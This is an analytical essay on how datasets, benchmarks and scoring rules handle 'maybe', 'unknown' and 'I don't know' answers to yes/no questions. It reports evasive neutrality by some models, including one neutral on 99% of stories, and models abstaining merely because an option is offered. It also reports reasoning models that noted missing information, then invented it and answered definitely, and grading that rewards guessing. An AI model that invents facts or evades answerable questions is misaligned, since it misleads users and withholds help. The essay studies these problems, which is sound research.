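*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) collects medical papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins taken before bypass surgery reduce irregular heartbeats afterwards. The answerer reads the paper's abstract without its conclusion and replies "yes", "no" or "maybe". Two trainee doctors labelled 1,000 of these questions, 11.0% of them as "maybe".

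Jin and colleagues introduce "maybe" as a label for uncertain cases, but their instructions apply it to answers that vary. A question gets "maybe" if the paper describes some conditions under which the answer is yes and others under which it is no, or if the question asks about several things and the answer is yes for only some of them. They concede that, strictly speaking, most research questions could get "maybe", because there are always some conditions that reverse the answer. That would make the task trivial, so exceptions alone don't justify the label. "Do patients benefit from drug X?" gets "yes" if the treated group did significantly better than the control group, even though some patients didn't benefit.

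That rule for answering a generic question works by comparison. If 30% of surgeons work with children and 10% of people in other jobs do, a similar rule would give "yes" to "Do surgeons work with children?" But if a paper broke the figure down by specialty, the same facts could support "maybe".

*SEMA-RAG* (2026) still uses the format, testing a medical system on 500 of the questions with the abstract removed so that the system has to find its own evidence. But each label describes what one paper found, so a system that finds other papers could have good reason to disagree with a "maybe".

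He, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *DuReader*, took questions from the logs of the Chinese search engine Baidu and labelled each answer to a yes/no question "yes", "no" or "depend". They didn't want a model to choose "yes" or "no" arbitrarily when the evidence conflicts. Because each answer gets its own label, one question can have both a "yes" answer and a "depend" answer. A description of the yes/no data on OpenI, a Chinese platform for sharing AI projects, gives two grounds for "depends", which the label doesn't distinguish: the matter has several cases with different answers, or the answer is itself uncertain.

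The finest distinctions come from research on conversation. Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020), in *I'd rather just go to bed*, had people write 34,268 replies to everyday yes/no questions without using "yes" or "no". Five other people then judged what each reply meant, and the majority verdict became the gold label. Plain "yes" and "no" account for 74% of the replies. The labels between them were these:

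| Label | Share | Example of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, subject to some conditions | 7.5% | "When someone's a master" (about enjoying drum solos) |
| Probably yes / sometimes yes | 3.6% | "I have a few that I like" (about liking mysteries) |
| Probably no | 3.4% | "It's supposed to rain" (about going fishing) |
| In the middle, neither yes nor no | 1.9% | "It was the same as always" (about having a good week) |
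| Not sure how the asker will interpret it | 0.2% | |

Even this scheme merges "probably yes", which for surgeons would be a guess about one person, with "sometimes yes", which would report a known mixture. The difference between "sometimes" and a condition isn't sharp either. In their instructions for writing replies, Louis and colleagues give "sometimes" as the meaning of "When the plot is also good", a reply about films with sad endings. Somebody who likes sad films when the plot is good likes them sometimes, but "sometimes" leaves out the condition.

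Later datasets merged more categories. Wang, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages*, used only "yes", "no" and "middle", and counted "yes under some conditions" as "yes". "Middle" includes both even splits and replies that don't respond to the question. On their definitions, it covers 2.8% of the replies that Louis and colleagues collected, 14.9% of those in a set of phone conversations, and between 12.7% and 33.7% in new test sets for eight languages. *Interpreting Answers to Yes-No Questions in User-Generated Content* (2023), which covers 4,442 exchanges on Twitter, groups "no" under certain conditions with "probably no". So "Yes, if she's a paediatric surgeon" would count as "yes" in the first scheme, and "No, unless she's a paediatric surgeon" would count as "probably no" in the second, although both replies describe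 the same situation.

"Unknown" has a much narrower meaning in *BBQ*, a test of social bias by Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021). A short text introduces two people, such as a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. By design, "unknown" is the right answer in half of the 58,492 examples. In the other half, a further sentence settles the matter, so "unknown" is always wrong. The test uses ten equivalent phrases, including "not known" and "cannot be determined", so that results don't depend on one word.

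Parrish and colleagues accept that some differences between groups are real. Older people are more likely to have trouble hearing, but that doesn't show that the older of two people in a story does. Similarly, if 30% of surgeons work with children, that doesn't show that a particular surgeon doesn't. *MASCRDM* (2026) still uses the test and justifies the "unknown" label in the same way, on the grounds that the text lacks the evidence to choose. That reason doesn't apply to the question about surgeons in general, because even complete evidence can show that some work with children and others don't.

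The fifth approach drops the single third answer. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) present AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. If a sentence has several readings, the pair gets a set of labels, each with a rewritten sentence. "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if it means they are married to each other, but leaves it open if it means only that each has a spouse. More than one label applies to 35.2% of the pairs, but this figure is a poor guide to how common ambiguity is in ordinary text because Liu and colleagues looked for ambiguous sentences.

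The set distinguishes a sentence with one reading that leaves the matter open from a sentence whose readings give different answers, while "maybe" would cover both. This difference shows in how ordinary readers label sentences. When nine people had to choose one label for each ambiguous pair, their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.67 when they labelled the rewritten versions, so much of the apparent disagreement came from people interpreting the sentences differently.

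### "Maybe" about things and "dunno" about celebrities

*Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023) uses two different third answers in the same game. One model, the guesser, has up to 20 turns to identify a hidden item. Another model, the judge, knows the item and answers each question with one word. The judge was GPT-3.5-turbo, and it saw only the hidden item and the current question, because including the earlier conversation made it less accurate.

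In one version, the hidden item is one of 500 things, including objects, animals, foods and professions, and the judge can answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". In the other, it is one of 500 celebrities, and "dunno" replaces "maybe". Zhang and colleagues explain that "maybe" suits a question like whether chopsticks are made of metal, because some are and some aren't, while "dunno" suits a question like whether a celebrity smokes, because that is private and the judge may not know. About 20% of the answers about things were "maybe", and under 1% of the answers about celebrities were "dunno".

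"Maybe" means that the members of a kind vary, while "dunno" means that the judge lacks information. Someone who inspected every pair of chopsticks in the world would therefore still answer "maybe", but someone who spent a week with the celebrity could probably replace "dunno" with "yes" or "no".

A profession is a kind, so the surgeon question should be treated like the chopsticks question. If the hidden item were "surgeon" and the guesser asked whether this person works with children, "maybe" would be right no matter how much the judge knew. For a particular famous surgeon, the answer would normally be "yes" or "no", and the judge would say "dunno" only if they didn't know.

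The gap between 20% and 1% may make the judge's ignorance look rarer than it was, because the instructions for celebrities told the judge not to say "dunno" if "yes" or "no" was possible, while the instructions for things had no such warning about "maybe". Each version also lacks an answer that the judge sometimes needs. When the judge doesn't know something about an object, it can't say so, and some of the "maybe" answers could be guesses. With celebrities, the judge has no answer for mixed cases. If it knows that someone smokes only at parties, "dunno" would be false. The figures also vary with the guesser, since different guessers ask different questions.

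Volunteers checked 300 of the judge's answers in each version and found errors in about 3%. Still, the sample games show that the judge uses "maybe" inconsistently. When asked whether a guitar requires electricity, the judge answered "maybe", which is a good answer because electric guitars do and acoustic ones don't. In one game where the item was a printer, the judge answered "maybe" when asked whether it is used for communication, but in two others it answered "no" to nearly the same question. Printers don't vary much in this respect, but it is unclear what counts as communication, so this "maybe" marks a borderline case rather than a difference among printers.

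### When people disagree about the answer

Some questions have no clear "yes" or "no" answer because people disagree, and these need another kind of answer. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) assembled ten sets of questions on which there is no consensus. They include matters of taste (whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music), moral dilemmas, and open scientific problems (whether there are parallel universes). Models could take a side or choose a neutral answer such as "debatable".

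GPT-4o gave neutral answers much more often when the prompt offered that option. On questions where evidence on the web conflicts, it was neutral 85% of the time with the option and 31% when it answered freely. On open scientific problems, the figures were 80% and 31%. GPT-4o also classified the free answers, so part of the difference could come from how it classified them. But when GPT-4o compared two written arguments on the conflicting-evidence questions, one for each side, it declared a tie less than 3% of the time, even though ties were allowed.

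"Debatable" would be a poor answer about surgeons, because two people who know the figures have no facts to debate. They might disagree about whether 30% is enough for "yes", but that is a question of what the word means.

Radharapu and colleagues also warn that a lack of consensus doesn't always justify neutrality. Their example is whether drinking alcohol is legal. Laws differ around the world, but a developer may want a model to give a definite answer in each region. The answer depends on the country, not on opinion, so "debatable" is wrong once the country is known.

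### The case for "maybe"

As a one-word answer to "Do surgeons work with children?", "maybe" avoids the false impressions that "yes" and "no" both give about a mixed kind. Louis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people in conversation gave indirect answers, partly to keep listeners from drawing the wrong conclusions from a curt "yes" or "no".

"Maybe" can also be informative. In twenty questions, it can mean that some members of a kind have the property and others lack it, which rules out every kind whose members all have it and every kind whose members all lack it. A "maybe" of this sort can eliminate many candidates, although Zhang and colleagues describe questions that get "no" or "maybe" as unproductive. A definite answer can do more harm. GPT-4 consistently failed to identify a yoga mat because in all five runs it asked whether the item was plastic and, after a "yes", kept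 guessing things that are typically plastic. Yoga mats also come in rubber and cork, so "maybe" would have been more accurate and might have kept the mat among the candidates.

Finally, "maybe" is useful where there is no room for a sentence, since a test, database field or game may need a small number of fixed answers. If the instructions define "maybe" as "true of some and false of others", an answerer who knows all the facts can still use it, and readers don't have to guess what it means. Without this option, answerers have to put mixed cases under "yes" or "no", where readers can't tell them apart from the clear cases.

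### The case against it

The first problem is that the literal answer to "Does a surgeon always work with children?" is "no", so "maybe" would treat a settled question as open. A defender could reply that some datasets are more lenient. Jin and colleagues label a question about whether a drug helps with all of diseases A, B and C "maybe" if it helps with only some of them, although the researchers acknowledge that strict logic would give a definite answer. In *DuReader*, an answer about removing wisdom teeth that begins "Not always" is labelled "depend". A defender could add that people who say "always" may be asking loosely, and that a bare "no" could suggest that surgeons never work with children.

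These replies show why somebody might want to say more than "no", but they don't make "maybe" a better one-word answer. "No, but some do" answers the question and corrects the possible misunderstanding. If a dataset treats "not always" as something other than "no", it can't measure whether a model understands "always".

A second objection is that "maybe" sounds like ignorance. Someone who answers "maybe" when asked whether surgeons work with children seems not to know about paediatric surgery. Defining the word in the instructions can fix this for people who read them, as players of twenty questions do, but not for someone who later sees "maybe" in a spreadsheet or a user who asks a chatbot an ordinary question. Zhang and colleagues switched to "dunno" when they wanted a word for ignorance, but in everyday English "maybe" can mean that too. "Sometimes" avoids false generalisations just as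 well without suggesting ignorance, so the argument from false generalisations supports having a third answer more than it supports the word "maybe".

"Sometimes" is ambiguous as an answer to a question about "a surgeon". It can mean that some surgeons work with children or that a typical surgeon does so on some days. "Some do" is clearer when the question is about surgeons in general.

The most serious worry is that models will use "maybe" to avoid answering. Jin and colleagues had to restrict it for that reason. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, models judged the same 100 stories about whether somebody had behaved badly, and Mistral 7B was neutral 99% of the time, GPT-4o 73% and Llama 3.1 70B 22%. People had split over them, so neutrality was defensible, but a model that is neutral 99% of the time may not be distinguishing between the stories. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes "unknown"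 as appropriate uncertainty when the text is ambiguous, but its subtitle also refers to "vacuous neutrality" in small models. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian counterpart to the test by Parrish and colleagues, counts "unknown" as a failure when the text contains the answer.

Models can overuse any permitted answer, including "maybe". Some lean towards "no" regardless of the question, but that isn't a reason to remove "no" from tests. *BBQ* discourages overuse of "unknown" by including a definite answer for half of its questions, so a model that always chooses "unknown" gets those wrong. A test that allows "maybe" likewise needs questions for which "maybe" is wrong, along with a scoring rule that doesn't reward evasion. In conversation there is no gold label to expose an evasive "maybe", so it is better to require a reason with it, though the reason usually makes "maybe" unnecessary.

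### Choosing an answer to the surgeon questions

The five reasons a "yes" or "no" may be unavailable call for different answers. The following procedure combines the distinctions above, and the order of its steps matters.

1. Fix the reading. Decide whether the question is about every surgeon, surgeons in general, some surgeon or other, or one surgeon in particular, using whatever the conversation provides.
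2. If the question makes a universal claim and there is a known exception, say "no". An answerer who checks first whether the kind is mixed will say "sometimes" to the "always" question and miss the easy answer.
3. If the question is about the kind in general and its members differ, say "sometimes" or "some do", and give the share if it is known.
4. If two plausible readings remain and give different answers, or if a particular circumstance decides the matter, say "it depends" and name what it depends on.
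5. Say "I don't know" only when the question is clear and has an answer that the answerer lacks.

Applied to the running example, with the invented figure of 30%, the steps give these answers:

| Question | Situation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a surgeon always work with children? | nobody has mentioned a particular surgeon | No. |
| Does the surgeon always work with children? | she treats patients only at a children's hospital | Yes. |
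| Do surgeons work with children? | the answerer knows the figures | Some do, about 30%. |
| Does this surgeon work with children? | nobody has picked one out | It depends on which surgeon you mean. |
| Does this surgeon work with children? | the surgeon has a name, but the answerer knows nothing about her practice | I don't know. |
| Does this surgeon work with children? | he operated on two sixteen-year-olds last year and otherwise treats adults | It depends on whether two patients of sixteen count. |

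"It depends" and "I don't know" are the hardest answers to tell apart. It helps to ask who could supply the missing information. The answer is "it depends" if the asker still has to specify something, such as which surgeon they mean or what counts as working with children, and "I don't know" if the question is already clear and the missing fact has to be looked up.

The test classifies some cases as *BBQ* would and others differently. In *BBQ*, the answer would be "unknown" both for an unidentified surgeon and for a named surgeon whose practice is unknown, because the text lacks the evidence in both cases. That may be enough for scoring a model on a fixed text, but the difference matters to a person who wants an answer, because they can remove the first problem by naming the surgeon.

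"It depends" can also be as evasive as "maybe" if the model doesn't specify on what, since almost everything depends on something. "It depends on the specialty" is informative because the asker then knows what to find out next. The model can also combine it with "some do", as in "Some do, depending on the specialty", to give both the mixture and its main cause.

### What one word loses

If a format allows only "maybe" for the last four rows of that table and for the "always" question, the asker can't tell what to do next. They can stop after "no", but they might ask which ones after "some do". They should name the surgeon after "it depends on which surgeon" and try another source after "I don't know".

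The loss also affects what the listener believes. The earlier worked example had 80 jobs in which nobody works with children, 10 in which 30% of people do and 10 in which 70% do. Suppose the listener in that example hears "maybe" and thinks two explanations are equally likely: either the answerer knows nothing about surgeons and would have said "maybe" in any case, or the answerer knows the facts and says "maybe" only about a mixed job.

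The 80 unmixed jobs then count for half, or 40, and the 20 mixed jobs count in full. The true group of 10 jobs therefore gets 10 parts out of 60:

| Answer about surgeons | Chance the listener gives to the true figure (30%) | Share the listener expects |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 30% | 58% |
| "No" | 8% | 5% |
| "Maybe", from someone who may not know | 17% | 17% |
| "I don't know" | 10% | 10% |
| "Some do and some don't" | 50% | 50% |
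| "About 30% do" | 100% | 30% |

An ambiguous "maybe" leaves the listener's expected share closer to the truth than "yes" does, but the listener assigns a lower probability to the true share. "Maybe" does worse than "some do and some don't" mostly because the listener suspects that the speaker doesn't know. If the listener were certain that "maybe" meant a mixed kind, the two answers would have the same effect. So in this example, a published definition of "maybe" helps a good deal, and stating the share helps more.

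If researchers record only "maybe", they also can't recover the detailed labels without asking people the questions again. Researchers who collect detailed labels can still merge them when a simpler scheme is useful, as Louis and colleagues did when they folded "probably yes / sometimes yes" into "yes".

### A clarifying question or a qualified sentence?

When the answer doesn't have to come from a fixed set, the answerer can ask what the question means or cover the possibilities in one sentence. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) compared such responses in short conversations. After a conversation that mentions a helicopter, an owl and a drum, the user asks, "Why can it fly?" "It" could be the helicopter or the owl, but not the drum. A model can ask which one the user means, hedge ("if you mean the owl..."), or simply answer.

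Ellinger and Groh count every clarifying question as correct, a hedge as correct if it names at least one of the things mentioned, and a plain answer as correct only if it covers both the helicopter and the owl. The best response of any type mentions these two and nothing else, because it deals with the ambiguity with the least effort for the reader. The five models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, tended either to commit to one interpretation or to cover all of them, and seldom hedged or asked. Asking for simple language made this worse, and asking a chatbot for a short, plain answer about surgeons might do the same.

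Counting every clarifying question as correct is too generous for the surgeon questions. If somebody asks "Does a surgeon always work with children?" and the reply is "Do you mean every surgeon?", they need an extra turn to settle something the answerer could have worked out. "No, though some surgeons treat only children" answers the likely reading and covers most of the other. The generic question doesn't need clarification either, because "Some do, mainly paediatric surgeons" is useful whatever the asker meant.

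A qualified sentence doesn't work when there are too many possibilities to list. No sentence can cover every person that "this surgeon" might refer to, so the answerer has to ask which surgeon is meant. A clarifying question is also better when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, as in the earlier example of a hospital's background checks.

To cover several readings in one sentence, the answerer also has to find them. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite ambiguous sentences so that each reading was clear, and human judges accepted its rewrites in only 32% of cases. In the same kind of check, judges accepted about 90% of the rewrites in the dataset. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and newer ones may do much better. The surgeon question is also easier than most of those sentences, because its two main readings differ only in whether "always" refers to surgeons or to one surgeon's working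 days.

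## How can a third answer be scored?

A test that accepts "maybe" needs a rule for scoring that answer, and the rule can decide which of two models looks better. One method makes "maybe" the gold label, the answer marked correct, for some questions and counts it as wrong on the rest. Another treats "maybe" as an abstention, which leaves the score unchanged. A test can also drop the single gold label and compare the model's answer with the annotator distribution, the share of human judges who chose each answer.

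### One set of answers, several winners

Suppose a test has 100 questions (all figures in this example are invented). Eighty are clear, like "Do all surgeons work with children?", and twenty are mixed, like "Do surgeons work with children?" Model A never answers "maybe", while Model B sometimes does.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear questions: right | 72 | 68 |
| Clear questions: wrong | 8 | 4 |
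| Clear questions: "maybe" | 0 | 8 |
| Mixed questions: "maybe" | 0 | 14 |
| Mixed questions: "yes" or "no" | 20 | 6 |

If "maybe" is the gold label for the mixed questions, A scores 72 and B scores 68 + 14 = 82.

Now suppose the test's builders could use only "yes" and "no" as labels, and labelled the mixed questions more or less at random. A model that answers "yes" or "no" to a mixed question then matches the label half the time, and "maybe" scores zero. With the same answers as before, model A scores 72 + 10 = 82 and model B scores 68 + 3 = 71.

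A penalty for errors can reverse the result again. With these labels, A has 18 wrong answers and B has 7, so if we deduct k points for each error, A scores 82 − 18k and B scores 71 − 7k. A has 11 more right answers than B and 11 more wrong ones, so they tie on 64 points at k = 1, and B wins with any larger penalty.

The simplest way to use an annotator distribution is to score each answer by the share of annotators who gave it. Suppose annotators all agree on the clear questions, but on the mixed ones a share m say "maybe" and the rest split evenly between "yes" and "no". Then A scores 82 − 10m and B scores 71 + 11m, so B wins if more than about 52% of annotators say "maybe" on the mixed questions. If none do, the scores are the same as with arbitrary labels, and if all do, they are the same as with a gold label of "maybe".

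| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | A model that always says "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe" is the gold label for mixed questions | 72 | 82 | 20 |
| Arbitrary yes/no labels, no penalty | 82 | 71 | 0 |
| Arbitrary yes/no labels, penalty of 1 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Arbitrary yes/no labels, penalty of 3 | 28 | 50 | 0 |
| Annotator shares, 40% say "maybe" | 78 | 75.4 | 8 |
| Annotator shares, 80% say "maybe" | 74 | 79.8 | 16 |

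A gold label for "maybe" rewards a model for recognising that surgeons differ. It gives no credit for expressing uncertainty, so B gets nothing for its eight "maybe" answers to clear questions, even if it was uncertain. It also encourages guessing. A model that assigns 40% probability to the label being "yes", 35% to "no" and 25% to "maybe" maximises its expected score by answering "yes", although that answer is probably wrong.

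Abstention scoring has the opposite weakness. It can reward a model for not answering when it doesn't know, but it gives "some do" no more credit than not answering, even if the model knows the facts about surgeons well.

Comparing a model's answers with those of annotators preserves real disagreement, which a single label hides. But it also rewards a model for sharing people's mistakes. In the experiment by Leslie and colleagues, adults said "yes" to "all ducks lay eggs" 51% of the time, so a model would score slightly higher for the wrong answer than for the right one. The share of annotators who give each answer is also noisy when there are few of them. If half of all people would call a question mixed, there is still a 37.5% chance that at most one or at least four members of a panel of five would call it mixed.

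A test can avoid part of the problem by offering two answers besides yes and no. These are "sometimes", with its own gold label, and "I don't know", worth zero. Suppose B answers "sometimes" on the 14 mixed questions and "I don't know" on the 8 clear ones. With a penalty of k per error, B scores 82 − 10k and A scores 72 − 28k, so B scores higher whatever the penalty. This works only if the model can distinguish its own ignorance from variation among surgeons, which the test should measure anyway.

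### How sure a model must be before committing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and "maybe" earns r points. If a model's preferred answer has a probability p of being right, committing to it earns on average

p − k(1 − p) = p(1 + k) − k

Committing is better than "maybe" when this exceeds r, which means when

p > (r + k) / (1 + k)

| Penalty for an error (k) | Points for "maybe" (r) | Commit if confidence exceeds |
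|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |

When "yes" and "no" are the only possible gold labels, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%. A small penalty, which sets the threshold at 50% or less, therefore never gives a well-informed model a reason to prefer "maybe". Half a point for "maybe" with no penalty is equivalent to a penalty of 1 with nothing for "maybe". With the half point, A in the example would score 82 and B would score 71 + 11 = 82, again a tie.

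The rule is older than language models. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule is to reject when the most probable class has a probability below 1 − t, where t is how much worse a rejection is than a right answer, divided by how much worse an error is than a right answer. With the points above, t is (1 − r)/(1 + k), so 1 − t is the same threshold. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of inputs.

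*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to the tests that developers compete on. Under right-or-wrong grading, k and r are both zero, so any answer with some chance of being right beats "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, used a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing an invented fact.

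Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, setting the penalty at t/(1 − t), and stating both in the instructions. A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also used penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because a test-taker can't otherwise know how cautious to be. They also want to change established benchmarks, since developers can ignore a separate honesty test while they compete on tests that reward guessing.

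The argument about incentives is sound, but a stated penalty only helps if models act on it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests eleven open models under stated scoring rules. At a threshold of 75%, ten of them scored worse than the zero they would have got by never answering, although for four of the ten the margin of error reached zero. Applying the threshold to the models' own estimates of whether their answers were true would have given all eleven a positive score, so the estimates were useful but the models made poor use of them.

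The surgeon question is also a poor fit for a confidence threshold. If a model can already report that 30% of surgeons work with children, no fact is missing. If the test still labels the question "yes" or "no", p is only the chance of guessing the annotator's choice. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover a related case. If somebody asks about "phones" and means landlines, a reply about mobile phones may be wrong, but nothing in the prompt shows why.

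### What AbstentionBench found

The broadest test of abstention is *AbstentionBench* by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, and most of the datasets also include answerable ones. Sixteen are existing general datasets, including *BBQ*, and the other four cover mathematics and science. For three of those four, the researchers took ordinary exam problems and made an unanswerable version of each by deleting everything before the final question.

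Kirichenko and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, underspecified context and underspecified intent. Context is underspecified if the text lacks a detail needed for the answer, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. Intent is underspecified if the question itself is incomplete, as when someone asks about a law without naming the country. "Does this surgeon work with children?" would count as underspecified intent if nobody had said who the surgeon was, and as underspecified context if a text introduced her but left out her specialty.

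"Do surgeons work with children?" is harder to classify. Kirichenko and colleagues left out one set of questions with answers that change over time, on the grounds that these questions had several answers rather than none. By that reasoning, the surgeon question doesn't call for abstention either, since "some do" answers it. Yet they instruct their grader to count a reply as abstention if it answers each reading of an ambiguous question. A benchmark with a single "should abstain" label can't distinguish "some do, depending on the specialty" from "I don't know".

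The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. The most striking result concerns models that developers had trained further to reason at length:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen 2.5 with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B (Llama 3.3 with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
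| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Reasoning training improved accuracy in both matched pairs but reduced recall by an average of 24 points. The models often wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then invented it and gave a definite answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Model size made little difference. Recall was 66%, 64% and 68% for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

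The finding about reasoning comes mainly from two open models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did almost as well as GPT-4o, and giving it more reasoning effort had mixed effects. All these models are old by late 2026.

Newer results on parts of the benchmark show a similar weakness in small models. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested Qwen3 reasoning models on 744 questions, some from AbstentionBench. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B got 92.1% of the answerable questions right and never abstained on them, but handled only 47.8% of the unanswerable ones correctly. A model also failed a question if it didn't finish its reasoning, so Qwen3-8B may have failed some of the unanswerable questions that way rather than by inventing an answer.

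### When offering "unknown" changes the answer

AbstentionBench mostly measures how often models fail to abstain when they should. Models can also make the opposite mistake and abstain because the test offers that option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 logic problems. Each problem stated some facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and every conclusion was one or the other. The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third option.

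The models chose the added option 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two problem sets. Adding the same option to four-answer multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Ling and colleagues varied the option to find out what caused the change:

- Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference.
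- Replacing it with an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.
- Relabelling the options A, B and C changed the rate by at most 6.3 points.
- Moving "Unknown" to a different place in the list changed it by at most 4.1 points.

So the number of options mattered far more than their wording. When the researchers removed "Unknown" again and re-asked the questions on which the models had chosen it, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the models knew about a third of these answers, because 32% known plus half of the remaining 68% is 66%.

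Ling and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the look of abstention. This is probably partly right, since the result with "Cerulean" is hard to explain otherwise. But in these logic problems, "Unknown" also means that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof may conclude that none exists. This would explain why the models chose "Unknown" more often for longer proofs, and why, when asked afterwards, they nearly always attributed the answer to the problem rather than to their own limits.

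Whether these abstentions were mistakes also depends on the scoring rule. At 66% accuracy, guessing scores higher than a "maybe" worth zero if wrong answers carry no penalty. With a penalty of more than about 2 points per wrong answer, abstaining on the whole group would have scored higher.

The models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on other problems where it was the right answer, so they weren't choosing it regardless of the problem. The effect shrank in larger Gemma models, so it may be weaker in the strongest models than in the three inexpensive ones that produced most of the results.

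The surgeon question has the same yes/no form as the problems that showed the large effect. If a model answers "yes" when offered two answers and "maybe" when offered three, the extra option may have let it express information it already had, or merely register uncertainty. Running clear questions with and without "maybe" would show how much the option lowers accuracy. Replacing "maybe" with an irrelevant word would show how many of the "maybe" answers depend on the word's meaning.

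### Can another model do the grading?

A program can count how often a model picks "maybe" from a list. When the model answers in free text, a judge has to classify responses such as "Some do, though many treat only adults" as answers or abstentions. In large tests, the judge is usually another language model.

Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to identify abstentions. When they checked it against human judgements of responses from two models, it was right 88% of the time. It found 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the responses it marked as abstentions were correctly marked. The 20-point and 28-point falls for reasoning models are too large to dismiss as ordinary grading errors, but a difference of two or three points between models means little.

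A more avoidable problem is that the grader's prompt included the gold label for whether abstention was appropriate. Although the prompt included a warning that this label could be wrong, a grader that relied on it would count more responses to unanswerable questions as abstentions, inflating every model's recall.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded 100 of its own responses to unanswerable questions, and its labels matched a human's on 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, it labelled the response an abstention and the human didn't. The paper accepts this bias on the grounds that it doesn't favour any particular model, but a check on only one model's responses can't establish that.

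*PhantomBench* (2026) reports better agreement. Its grader matched the human consensus on 120 responses at least as well as each of four annotators did. But all its questions were about things that don't exist, and abstention is easier to define for those than for questions about surgeons.

Even a reliable grader can apply an unhelpful definition. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts hedging, "I don't know" and requests for clarification as the same response. By contrast, the accuracy instructions in *Over-Searching* count a wrong statement as wrong even if it begins with "it is possible that". A reply like "Possibly yes" could therefore get credit as an abstention on one test and be marked wrong on another.

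Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) use no model graders in *CausalDS*. They generate data from causal relationships they specified, so they know which questions the data can answer. The model being tested writes its answer to a file, using a fixed value such as "unknown" to abstain, and a program compares it with the correct answer. Many answers are numbers, which the program normally scores by the size of the error. But if the model abstains on an answerable question, the program records a failure, so the model can't keep bad estimates out of its average by abstaining.

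A test about surgeons could similarly let the model explain its answer freely and then choose one label from a defined list. A program would score the label, and people could read a sample of the explanations to check whether the labels matched them.

### Making "maybe" hard to abuse

In the worked example, always saying "maybe" scores 20 points only because 20 of the 100 questions are mixed. If 60 were mixed, the same strategy would score 60. Measuring only recall on the mixed questions is worse, because a model that always says "maybe" gets 100%.

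The remedy is to report two error rates. The rate of missed maybes is the share of mixed questions that the model answers "yes" or "no", and the rate of needless maybes is the share of clear questions that it answers "maybe".

| | Missed maybes | Needless maybes | "Maybe" rate on mixed questions minus rate on clear ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Model B | 30% | 10% | 60 points |
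| Always "maybe" | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| "Maybe" at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The last column is a quick check for gaming, because any model that ignores the question scores about zero. Precision, the share of "maybe" answers that were appropriate, is less dependable because it varies with the mix of questions. B's precision is 14 out of 22, or 64%, but the same behaviour would give 88% on a test with equal numbers of mixed and clear questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found precision close to 100% on most of their datasets and concluded that models rarely abstain too much, but how often models abstained on answerable questions would have been more direct evidence.

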